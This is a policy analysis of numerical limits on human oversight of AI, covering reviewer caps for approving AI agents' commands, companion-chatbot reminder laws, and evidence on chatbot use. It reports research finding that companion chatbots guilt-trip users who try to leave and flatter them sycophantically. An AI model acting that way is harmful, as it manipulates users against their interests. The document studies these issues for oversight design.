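A workload limit could give reviewers enough time to check each case properly. For example, a hypothetical reviewer who needs 90 seconds per case and has six usable hours in a shift can properly check 240 cases. If the employer assigns 400, the reviewer has 54 seconds for each.

Suppose one case in 100 is bad, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad cases at the slower pace and 50 percent at the faster one. A shift of 240 cases contains 2.4 bad ones on average, and the reviewer misses 0.48 of them. A shift of 400 contains 4 bad ones, and the reviewer misses 2. Raising the workload by two-thirds roughly quadruples the misses. Over 250 shifts, the reviewer misses 500 bad cases instead of 120.

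Whether a limit of 240 protects anyone depends on what happens to the other 160 cases. This comparison leaves them out, which makes the limit look obviously right.

| How the employer handles 400 cases | Reviewer hours | Bad cases caught | Bad cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks all 400 in a hurry | 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One reviewer checks 240 properly, and 160 go through unchecked | 6 | 1.92 | 2.08 |
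| Two reviewers share the 400 and check them all properly | 10 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

If cases beyond the workload limit go through unchecked, the limit makes things slightly worse, because the hurried reviewer looks at more cases and catches more bad ones in total than the careful one. A workload limit therefore also needs to require that unreviewed cases wait until someone has reviewed them.

Proper review of all 400 cases takes four extra hours and prevents 1.2 misses, which is about 3 hours and 20 minutes of a reviewer's time per prevented miss. That time is well worth spending if a miss means paying €20,000 to a fraudster, but hard to justify if it means a misfiled expense claim that somebody will correct next month, so no single number of cases per hour can suit both.

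The result also depends on the two catch rates, which nobody has measured for most kinds of review. If working faster reduced detection only from 80 to 75 percent, the hurried reviewer would miss an average of 1 bad case per 400 cases instead of 0.8, so the four extra hours would prevent only 0.2 misses. The studies of radiologists and programmers did not vary the pace of work, so we can't get the rates from them. Anthropic's test comes closer, but it tracked the number of earlier requests, not the time available for each.

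### Four possible requirements

A rule-maker could limit the number of cases, set a minimum time for each, require a minimum catch rate, or reduce what people have to review. The wording and figures below are illustrative.

| Requirement | Possible wording | How a company could comply without improving review |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rate | No reviewer shall decide more than 40 cases in any hour | Bundle ten actions into one case |
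| Minimum review time | The "approve" button shall stay inactive for 60 seconds | Let reviewers look at something else while they wait |
| Minimum catch rate | Reviewers shall reject at least 80 percent of seeded errors | Seed only obvious errors |
| Escalation | A person shall approve every payment above €1,000 | Split a large payment into small ones |

A maximum rate is the closest equivalent to the alarm limits. An inspector can check it from the system's logs, and specifying "in any hour" stops an employer from saving half the day's cases for the last hour. The main difficulty is that cases vary. A limit of forty an hour may be too low for one-line commands and would be far too high for contracts. A limit would have to apply to a defined type of case, as the NIOSH lifting equation depends on the kind of lift.

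The limit also has to apply to each person, not each AI system. In *Running auto mode in production*, which Anthropic published to promote the feature, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once. If each session could send 40 requests an hour, the engineer might face 160. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of such systems.

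Counting approvals can miss other kinds of supervision too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had apparently switched from reading every request to watching the work, so a limit on approvals would not affect them.

A minimum review time is easier to build into a product, which suits the European Commission's preference for requirements on products over requirements on companies. It also sets a maximum rate for someone who reviews one case at a time, since a 60-second minimum allows at most 60 approvals an hour. But a reviewer with four windows open could run four timers at once, so the software would have to run a single timer for each reviewer.

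In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This is weaker evidence than it looks that more time leads to better review, because part of the difference must come from repairing the code after finding the problem. Making the others wait five more minutes might have achieved very little. Software also cannot easily detect whether someone is using the time well. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who fixed a defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it, so a system that treated typing as a sign of attention would have favoured the second group.

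A minimum review time can at least stop an employer from pretending that someone has checked everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A 30-second minimum would have limited them to 40 answers, so the university would have had to provide more time or decide openly which answers nobody would check.

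Of the four requirements, only a minimum catch rate for seeded errors measures whether review works. It reflects the combined effects of workload, skill, fatigue and screen design, and it leaves the employer free to choose a remedy. But a reviewer who rejects every case catches every seeded error, so the rule also needs a limit on how many good cases reviewers may reject. How an auditor selects and scores the errors matters just as much and largely determines who passes, given the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks in the coding study.

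Seeding errors might also improve review, because it gives people something to find. In the coding study, participants who had just seen an obvious failure fixed 12 of the next 24 silent defects. When a correct task came in between, participants fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the effect does fade that quickly, an employer would have to seed errors very often to keep people alert, and each seeded case takes time away from real ones.

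An employer could respond to a low score by replacing the reviewer instead of reducing the workload. NIOSH's advisers faced a similar choice between changing a heavy job and selecting stronger workers. Selecting reviewers is reasonable if some people lack the necessary skill, but it is unfair, and probably useless, if the employer keeps dismissing people for missing errors when nobody could sustain the required pace of review.

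Escalating only high-impact actions addresses the cause of the overload by reducing how many actions a person must review. The engineer in Anthropic's example lets the automatic check handle his own coding but reviews actions that affect other teams. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that sending more can make the system less safe because the reviewer tires.

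The number of bad cases that go through depends on how well the software selects cases for review. Suppose it approves 360 of the 400 cases and sends 40 to a person, who needs one hour to review them at 90 seconds each. If the 40 include 3.5 of the 4 bad cases, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those, 1.2 bad cases go through in total. That is fewer than the hurried reviewer's 2, in a sixth of the working time. If the 40 include only 2 of the 4 bad cases, 2.4 go through, which is worse than the hurried reviewer's result.

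The selection is difficult even for people. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A rule could avoid some of this disagreement by listing the actions that always need approval, such as deleting a database or paying a new recipient. Such a list will be incomplete, and many small actions can add up to a large loss. To find out what its software had missed, the company would need to check a random sample of the cases that no person reviewed.

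These four requirements work best together. An escalation rule can reduce the number of cases, a maximum rate can keep the remaining cases from overwhelming the reviewer, and seeded errors can test whether the arrangement works. A fixed waiting time adds the least, except before a rare, irreversible action where a minute's delay does almost no harm.

### When AI helps the reviewer

A company could object that any such limit will soon be outdated. If another AI system summarises each case and points out what looks wrong, a reviewer who once handled 40 cases an hour might manage 200. A rule based on unaided reading would then waste reviewers' time and could discourage companies from using a safer method.

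Anthropic's results support this objection. Its automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, compared with 13.6 percent for the testers, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. However, Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

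The testers would also have added little to the automatic check. It let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of them, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. People and software seem to have tended to miss the same commands, so a company cannot assume that a person will catch what its software misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible only if they review those changes far more carefully than the testers reviewed ordinary requests.

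An assistant that advises the reviewer adds another risk, because its advice can be wrong. A note of "no problems found" is also a recommendation, and the radiologists' results show that a wrong recommendation can mislead a reviewer. The assistant could make the reviewer faster and more accurate overall while making a few errors almost impossible to catch.

A well-written limit could allow for better tools without relying on the supplier's claims about them. It could set a default of 40 cases an hour and permit a higher rate if reviewers using the tool catch at least as many errors at that rate, including errors the tool missed. The test should measure reviewers' performance, not just their opinion of the tool. In the alarm experiments, 80 percent of the professional operators preferred a display that grouped alarms by priority, but Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators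 in alarm management*, found no statistically significant improvement in their response times.

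## Time limits and reminders in chatbot laws

Companion chatbots are AI services that simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. Laws on them specify when providers must remind users of certain things, whereas the EU AI Act gives no figure for how many cases a reviewer may handle or how long a shift may last. In China, providers must remind users to watch the time after more than two hours of continuous chatting. In New York, providers must notify users at least every three hours that they are not communicating with a human.

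An employer can shorten a reviewer's shift, but no one sets the hours of a person using a chatbot at home, so the laws make the company that offers the chatbot responsible for time limits and reminders.

### The intervals and who they cover

The table's entries for China follow the law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The New York wording comes from the statute, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), and the state's start date and penalty come from Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). The entries for the other three states come from Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

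| Law | Who must receive the notice | When | Required content | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | All users | Each time continuous use passes 2 hours | Pay attention to usage time | 15 July 2026 | Order to correct or stop the service; fines up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |
| New York | All users | At the start (at most once a day), then at least every 3 hours | The user is not communicating with a human | 5 November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
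| California | Users the company knows are minors | At least every 3 hours | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human | 1 January 2026 | An injured person can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | At least every 3 hours | Take a break; the output is artificial | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
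| Washington, general rule | All users | At the start, then at least every 3 hours | The chatbot is artificial and not human | 1 January 2027 | Claims under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Washington, minors | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | At the start, then at least every hour | As in the general rule | 1 January 2027 | As in the general rule |

China's maximum fine for a serious breach that harms nobody is about $15,000, which a company in New York could owe for a single day of violations. But Chinese regulators can also shut the service down, which a large company would fear much more than the fine.

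The laws also differ on which products count as companions. China excludes customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. California and Washington define companions mainly by what a system can do, so their laws may cover a general-purpose assistant that some people treat as a friend. Oregon's definition is narrower and covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

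More states have followed. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a review from the middle of the year, names eleven states with such laws and groups them by interval:

- Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users.
- California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require one every three hours for minors only.
- Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

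A bill in Hawaii was then awaiting the governor's signature, and Arizona's governor had vetoed another.

California has since gone beyond reminders. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Under the June version of one bill on the subject, a child could by default spend at most one hour on a single conversation and two hours a day in total, and only a parent could change those settings (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, *SB 1119*). Prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Legislators could still amend those figures after June.

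A cap of this kind is much stronger than a reminder, because a child can dismiss a reminder and carry on, while a cap ends the conversation unless a parent has agreed to more time. A cap is also more likely to cut off a child in the middle of something important, including a request for help.

### Reminders about the chatbot and reminders about time

These laws involve two different messages, which accounts of them often merge. One tells users that the chatbot is not human, which corrects or prevents a false belief. The other tells them how long they have been chatting, or suggests a break, which helps someone who has lost track of time. A user may need one message without the other, since someone who knows the chatbot is software can still lose track of time, and someone who has been chatting for only five minutes may think it is human.

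If an adult chats for five hours without a pause, a service in China must display a message about usage time after two hours and again after four. In New York, the service must repeat after three hours that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to mention the time or suggest a break. China also requires a notice that the user is dealing with AI, but sets no interval for it.

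New York's governor presented the three-hour notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, Flack Broadcasting's repost of the official announcement. The notice may do that simply by appearing on the screen. But if the aim is to get people to stop, a message telling them to stop would be a more obvious choice.

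Lawyers' summaries can mislead a company about its duties. Morrison Foerster describes the New York notice as stating that the AI cannot feel human emotions, but the enacted section does not require this. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's full text, the reminder applies to everyone, and users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction must also get a pop-up or similar notice that AI generated what they are reading.

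China also softened its time reminder during drafting. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the December draft would have required services to ask users to take a break after two hours. Under the final text, a service can comply with a line such as "You have been chatting for two hours, so please keep an eye on the time."

Gluck points out that California's law applies to "continuing" interactions but does not define how long a pause must be to restart the count toward a reminder. A teenager might chat from 4 pm to 9.45 pm with a 15-minute break for dinner at 6.45. If the break restarts the count, each session lasts 2 hours 45 minutes and no reminder is due in five and a half hours of use; otherwise, at least one is due. A usable rule need not be highly precise, but it would at least state that a pause of less than, say, 30 minutes does not restart the count.

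California's rule for minors has a larger gap, because it protects only users the company knows are minors. A company that never asks users their age may have to remind few of them. Oregon's "reason to believe" standard probably obliges companies to act on signs of age, such as a user's mention of homework and a tenth-grade teacher.

### What the laws have changed so far

The Chinese rules changed products before any regulator imposed a fine. Around the 15 July deadline, Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Tencent's Yuanbao had done so on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million.

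These closures probably resulted from providers' broader duties rather than the two-hour reminder, which any of the companies could have met by adding a pop-up. Providers may not induce emotional dependence by catering excessively to users, and they may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. These duties set no numerical limit, and the companies apparently found it safer to remove the feature than to argue about what was allowed.

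The closures hurt some of the people the rules were meant to protect. Some users lost personas modelled on dead relatives, and others lost a companion they had spoken to every day for two years, with about ten days' notice. Smaller apps kept running, so users could move to services that might have weaker safeguards. ByteDance directed Doubao users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, whose July privacy policy left the mode for minors largely optional.

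Formal enforcement in the United States has barely begun. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, Just Security reported that the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action. State laws do not depend on that inquiry, but Oregon's and Washington's are not yet in force.

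California's law lets people sue only if they suffered an injury as a result of a violation. A family suing over a missing three-hour notice would have to show that its absence made a difference, which is hard to do when nobody knows whether the notices work. This requirement weakens trade groups' complaint that a technical glitch could make a company liable for missing one notice, which is reported in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became the law.

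### Why two hours, or three, or one?

California's legislative record gives a purpose for the reminders but no reason for setting the interval at three hours. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 243* (2025), surveys concerns about addiction, isolation and suicide and presents the reminders as a way to counteract some of them. It does not compare three hours with any other interval, and the Assembly committee's July analysis gives no reason for the choice either.

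The Assembly committee cited a figure from a website that compiles statistics, which put average use of Character.AI, a popular companion service, at about two hours a day per user. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would still finish an hour before California's first reminder, and someone who spread them over the day would not get the reminder either. The three-hour rule therefore reaches only unusually long conversations. That could be sensible if the aim is to protect the heaviest users, but the committee did not make that argument.

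The bill's history gives another reason to doubt that the three-hour figure came from a measurement. Early versions would have given all users a notice saying only that the chatbot was not human. The California Legislature later limited the notice to known minors and added advice to take a break, but kept the three-hour figure. It is hard to see what evidence could have supported that figure in both versions.

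The Assembly committee also rejected the industry's claim that general-purpose chatbots need no reminder because they rarely deceive anyone. It answered that the bill addressed emotional entanglement as well as deception. That is a good reason to cover such chatbots, but a poor reason to require a notice that mainly stated that the chatbot was not human.

China's regulator has explained its rules in general terms. China Daily reports that the official aims are to promote healthy development of the services, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. These aims do not explain the choice of two hours rather than three.

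All eleven states on MultiState's list use three hours for at least some users. Their agreement would be weak evidence for the figure if later legislatures copied it from earlier ones, as successive editions of MIL-STD-1472 copied limits on knobs and levers from earlier editions.

### Research on heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on the effects of regular chatbot use. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups for four weeks. The groups differed in whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and in whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

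People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This held across the different voices and topics. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have chosen to use it more. A forced break would help much more in the first case.

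The trial also cannot show where to set a time limit, because its participants averaged only about five minutes a day with the chatbot, and a three-hour conversation is about 36 times as long.

Guingrich and Graziano ran a slightly shorter trial of a companion chatbot with 183 people. For 21 days, one group chatted with it for ten minutes a day while the other played word games. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. This is mildly reassuring about light use, but each person in the chatbot group chatted for only about three and a half hours in total, and a New York user can chat for almost that long in one evening before the first repeat notice.

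Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. A reminder whose wording made the chatbot seem less human might therefore reduce those effects. But participants were not randomly assigned to see it as humanlike, and those who saw it that way tended to want social contact more in the first place.

Some harm may not depend on long use. The California Assembly committee's 2026 analysis describes research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right. A reminder after one, two or three hours would come too late to prevent an effect that appears in the first few minutes.

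The clearest experimental evidence is about users trying to leave a chat. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al.) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In 37 percent of them, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

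These experiments show that a chatbot's reply can keep someone in a conversation longer. A reminder to take a break may achieve little if the chatbot's next message is a plea to stay. The experiments measured extra time and messages in a short chat, so they do not show that manipulative farewells cause lasting dependence.

Several laws restrict how a chatbot may respond when a user tries to leave. In China, a service must stop promptly when the user asks to leave and may not use further conversation to keep them. For minors, Oregon and Washington require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from simulating distress or loneliness when the user wants to go. Washington's rule also covers statements that discourage breaks. These rules set no time interval, but they have better experimental support than the rules that do. An inspector can also test compliance easily by saying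 goodbye to the chatbot a few hundred times and reading its replies.

### Whether reminders could do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion paper that reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Many users of companion chatbots already know they are talking to software. Repeated reminders may tell them nothing new and may make those with few other sources of support feel more alone.

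The paper argues this but does not report a trial in which reminders left people worse off. The argument is still plausible enough that legislators should take it seriously. Just Security cites research in which brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. If isolated people get the most comfort from a chatbot, a notice that interrupts it may also affect them the most.

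The objection applies most strongly to one part of the Chinese rules. When a provider detects that a user is becoming excessively dependent, it must prominently remind them that AI produced the conversation. These users are the most likely to find the reminder painful, and a suggestion to phone a friend might serve them better.

There is still a good case for reminders. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis describes the death of a Belgian man who had become increasingly anxious about climate change. He confided in a chatbot and came to believe it was a real person, and the conversations turned to suicide. Users can forget that they are talking to a chatbot, and those who do may be in serious danger. A notice costs a company almost nothing, and most users can ignore it without harm. But one line of text probably would not correct a belief that had grown over weeks.

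The objection is also much weaker against reminders about time, because a message like "You have been chatting for two hours" does not belittle the relationship or tell a lonely person that nobody is there. A legislature worried about both excessive use and isolation could therefore require time reminders at a fixed interval, but require the notice that the chatbot is not human only at the start and whenever a user seems confused about it.

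Evidence on this question could also matter in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the California bill partly on free speech grounds, although it did not single out the three-hour notice. As the Senate committee explained, US courts generally uphold a rule on commercial speech if it directly advances a substantial government interest. Protecting children's mental health is clearly such an interest. Whether a notice every three hours directly advances it is a factual question, and a state would have a stronger case if somebody had tested it.

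### What a study would have to measure

The right interval between reminders depends first on how long conversations last. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 200 last more than one hour and 10 last more than three. If one in twenty people stops at the first hourly notice, that notice ends 10 conversations, as many as a three-hour notice would end if everybody obeyed it. The hourly notice also interrupts 190 people who carry on, and if harm starts only after the third hour, most of those interruptions are pointless.

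Companies already have the data on conversation length. China's rules require providers to cover usage time and users' ages in the safety assessments they file with regulators, so its regulator could check how many people a two-hour reminder reaches. To find out whether the reminder helps them, a study would have to measure several outcomes:

- **Total use over a day and a week.** Someone who stops at the reminder may come back ten minutes later or open another app.
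- **Sleep and time with other people.** A shorter conversation is of little value if the user spends the saved hour scrolling through videos.
- **Loneliness and emotional dependence over several weeks.** These are among the harms that legislators gave as their reason for acting.
- **Distress just after the notice.** This would test the concern that reminders hurt isolated users, whose results the researchers should report separately.
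- **Beliefs about the chatbot.** A notice that it is not human should reduce confusion among people who were confused.
- **The response to later notices.** People may read the first one and dismiss the tenth without looking, as drivers may do with an alarm that sounds too often.

Starting in July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but a yearly total cannot show whether a crisis came before or after a reminder.

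The study would also need to vary the interval and the wording separately. From January 2027, chatbots will have to show 15-year-olds in Washington a notice every hour that the chatbot is not human, and show those in Oregon a suggestion every three hours to take a break. If teenagers in Washington slept better than those in Oregon, the cause could be the shorter interval, the different message or Washington's wider ban on manipulative techniques. Comparing the two states may also not be possible for long, because Gluck expects that some companies may show hourly notices to everyone to avoid having to work out who is a minor.

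## The evidence a binding limit on human-AI interaction would need

A company that has to hire reviewers or interrupt its users to comply with a limit can fairly ask what the limit achieves. Before a committee makes a numerical limit mandatory, it should have evidence on five points.

1. *The limit predicts harm.* Damage is more likely when people work beyond the limit than when they stay within it.
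2. *It holds for the people it covers.* A number that suits experienced radiologists may not suit trainees.
3. *It survives practice and habituation.* With practice people may outgrow a limit, and with habituation they may stop noticing the signal it relies on.
4. *Different testers get the same result.* Otherwise a supplier can shop around for a lenient laboratory.
5. *It does more good than its side effects do harm.*

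Harm is the right thing to measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But a serious loss may occur only once in many thousands of cases, so most studies will have to count missed errors instead. The committee then needs evidence that a faster pace leads to more missed errors, and that missed errors lead to losses. The link between missed errors and losses is weak in an office where the accounts department catches most bad payments before the money leaves.

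A study's results can depend on who takes part. Researchers often recruit crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found across 420 papers that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. A limit based on studies of crowdworkers might therefore be wrong for benefits officers.

Habituation takes longer to appear than most experiments last. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), David Bates of Harvard University worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. To check this, researchers would have to test the same reviewers in their first week and again after, say, six months.

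Testers can also disagree because they measure differently. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that some experiments estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from as few as 15. With 15 images, one mistake changes a person's score by almost 7 percentage points. Before a limit becomes binding, two laboratories should run the same test on the same AI system, each with its own participants, and compare results.

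Even a sensible rule can have side effects. At the same workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff then had only difficult calls, one after another, and became more stressed and anxious. A rule that sends only high-impact cases to a reviewer could have the same effect on reviewers, so a study of it should measure strain as well as errors.

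Many provisions of MIL-STD-1472 would not have met all five requirements on this list when they first became binding, and some were still worth having. With only partial evidence, a committee could reasonably adopt a cheap, easily reversed limit if it published the gaps in the evidence and set a date for the limit to lapse unless somebody filled them. But a cap that doubles an employer's wage bill needs evidence on all five points.

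### How many people a study needs

Suppose a committee suspects that reviewers miss more errors at 60 cases an hour than at 40, and wants to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20 to 30 percent. Researchers assign reviewers to the two paces at random, seed known errors among real cases and count how many each group misses. The number of judgments needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

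With p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.3, this is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 291 after rounding up. The terms mean the following:

- A **judgment** is one reviewer's decision on one seeded error. Decisions on correct cases do not count toward the 291.
- **p₁ and p₂** are the miss rates at the two paces, and p(1 − p) measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance.
- **1.96** sets the significance level at 5 percent. If pace made no difference, the study would still report one 5 percent of the time.
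- **0.84** sets the power at 80 percent. If the miss rate really does rise from 20 to 30 percent, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so one such study in five would fail to.
- **(p₂ − p₁)²** makes small differences expensive to detect. A rise from 20 to 25 percent would take about 1,091 judgments per group.

The formula assumes independent judgments, but several judgments by one person usually are not independent, as with repeated trials of a medical device. The correlation within persons measures how alike one person's judgments are. A correlation of 0 means that two judgments by one reviewer are no more alike than judgments by two different reviewers. If the correlation is 1, each reviewer catches everything or misses everything, so 20 judgments by one reviewer provide no more information than one.

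If each person judges m seeded errors and the correlation is ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgments, a multiplier called the design effect. For 20 errors per person and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Each group then needs 291 × 2.9, or about 844 judgments, which takes 43 people.

| Seeded errors per person | People per group, if the correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|
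| 1 | 291 |
| 5 | 82 |
| 20 | 43 |
| 100 | 32 |

Adding more errors per person soon stops reducing the number of people needed, and no number of errors would bring it below 30 per group. The correlation is a guess until somebody runs a pilot study. If it were 0.3, the study would need 98 people per group instead of 43.

The reviewing time depends mostly on how rare the errors are. If one case in 20 contains a seeded error, each person has to review 400 cases to meet 20 of them. That takes 10 hours at the slower pace and 6 hours 40 minutes at the faster one, or about 717 hours for all 86 people. If one case in 100 contains an error, the total is almost 3,600 hours. People find frequent errors more easily than rare ones, so if researchers seed errors more densely to save time, the result might not apply to real work. Both groups also need shifts of the same length, or the study won't be able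 to separate the effects of pace and fatigue.

Even a clear result would show only that 60 cases an hour is worse than 40. The right limit could be 50, or it could be 30, since missing a fifth of all errors may already be unacceptable. Testing four paces would take 172 people. Testing whether the faster pace harms beginners more than experts would take roughly four times the original 86 people, if the study had to detect a ten-point gap between the two groups' increases in missed errors.

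### What experiments on people and AI have found

The study should also measure the AI system working alone, because adding a person does not always improve the result. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did considerably better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

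The shortfall was 0.23 in Hedges' g, a measure that divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. Researchers use it to compare results in different units, such as accuracy and error. A shortfall of 0.23 is usually considered small.

One experiment in the analysis shows how the pattern arises. It gave people an AI system that was 73 percent accurate on two different tasks.

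| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule it. If so, reviewers help least on tasks where the AI outperforms them. This matters for oversight rules because, in more than 95 percent of the systems analyzed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

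The 2026 analysis repeats the earlier one for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents find and read the papers, extract the numbers, and add new studies on a schedule. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 comparisons with people working alone, in which the human-AI combination was better by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combination was 0.35 worse than the better of the two. Results varied widely, and over 92 percent of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

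A committee cannot use either average to decide how many cases a reviewer should handle. The 2024 comparison included factors such as the type of task and the presence of explanations, but not cases per hour or length of shift. The averages also do not weight errors by the harm they cause. A reviewer who wrongly overrides ten trivial decisions and stops one ruinous payment lowers the system's accuracy but may prevent serious harm. But if the AI does better alone and the reviewer stops no serious errors, the employer should reconsider why the reviewer is there rather than cap the reviewer's pace.

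### Frameworks and voluntary standards

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It describes three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can be effective:

- In *handover*, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- In *error detection*, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
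- In *synergy*, the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

On average, the experiments did not show synergy, so a law requiring it would probably exclude many systems in use. Error detection is a more realistic legal minimum, and it can be tested with deliberately inserted errors.

The framework also includes a template for documenting who monitors what, with what authority and how often. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people shared the oversight and each might leave the job to the other. A buyer could easily require such a document, but the template contains no numerical limits.

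International standards are mostly at an earlier stage or only advisory. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers robots, intelligent software and autonomous systems. It is a technical report, which informs readers but sets no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, warns on its page for the report, also titled *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, that the report's coverage of individual applications can be incomplete. A separate document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, went out for public comment in November 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes its content as guidance.

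A newer ISO/IEC project, *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming*, is meant to set requirements for organisations that develop, produce or use AI. It began only in June 2026, according to the DIN source of the same title, so a company cannot yet comply with it. Microsoft, Google and Apple have their own design guidelines. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) surveys these alongside the official standards and lists the absence of a universal framework among the main obstacles.

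The proposal closest to what a binding limit needs is HAISTE (Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation). HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) describes a method for testing people and AI together, including whether people notice when the AI is wrong and how its presence changes their performance. The standard would apply both inside and outside workplaces, so it could cover a test of chatbot reminders. Testing would start early in development and continue as the AI system changes.

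A working group of 12 people from the US Department of Defense, industry and universities, with some international members, has been preparing HAISTE since October 2024. Before it can become an American National Standard, HFES has to canvass interested organisations for evidence of consensus. HFES stopped taking names for that canvass in September 2025. In 2026, HFES's *Technical Standards* listed neither a finished HAISTE standard nor a draft open for comment.

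Even a finished HAISTE would not bind anyone by itself. HFES intends it as an "industry guidance standard" and puts legal compliance outside its scope. Its main value to a regulator would be a common test method, which would make results from different laboratories comparable. The regulator would still have to choose the pass mark and write it into law.

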